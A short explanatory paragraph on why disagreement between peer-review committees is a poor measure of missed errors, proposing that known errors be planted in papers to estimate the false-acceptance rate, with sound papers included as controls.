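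The rate at which two conference committees disagree is a poor guide to how many errors they miss. Reviewers also judge whether a paper is interesting, and they may disagree about that while agreeing that it is correct. Two reviewers can also agree because both overlooked the same mistake, and NeurIPS doesn't ask them to verify every line. An asker can measure the false-acceptance rate by planting known errors in papers and counting how many the reviewers report, much as Carlsmith suggests for philosophical arguments. The asker should include some sound papers too, because a reviewer who objects to everything will report every planted error.
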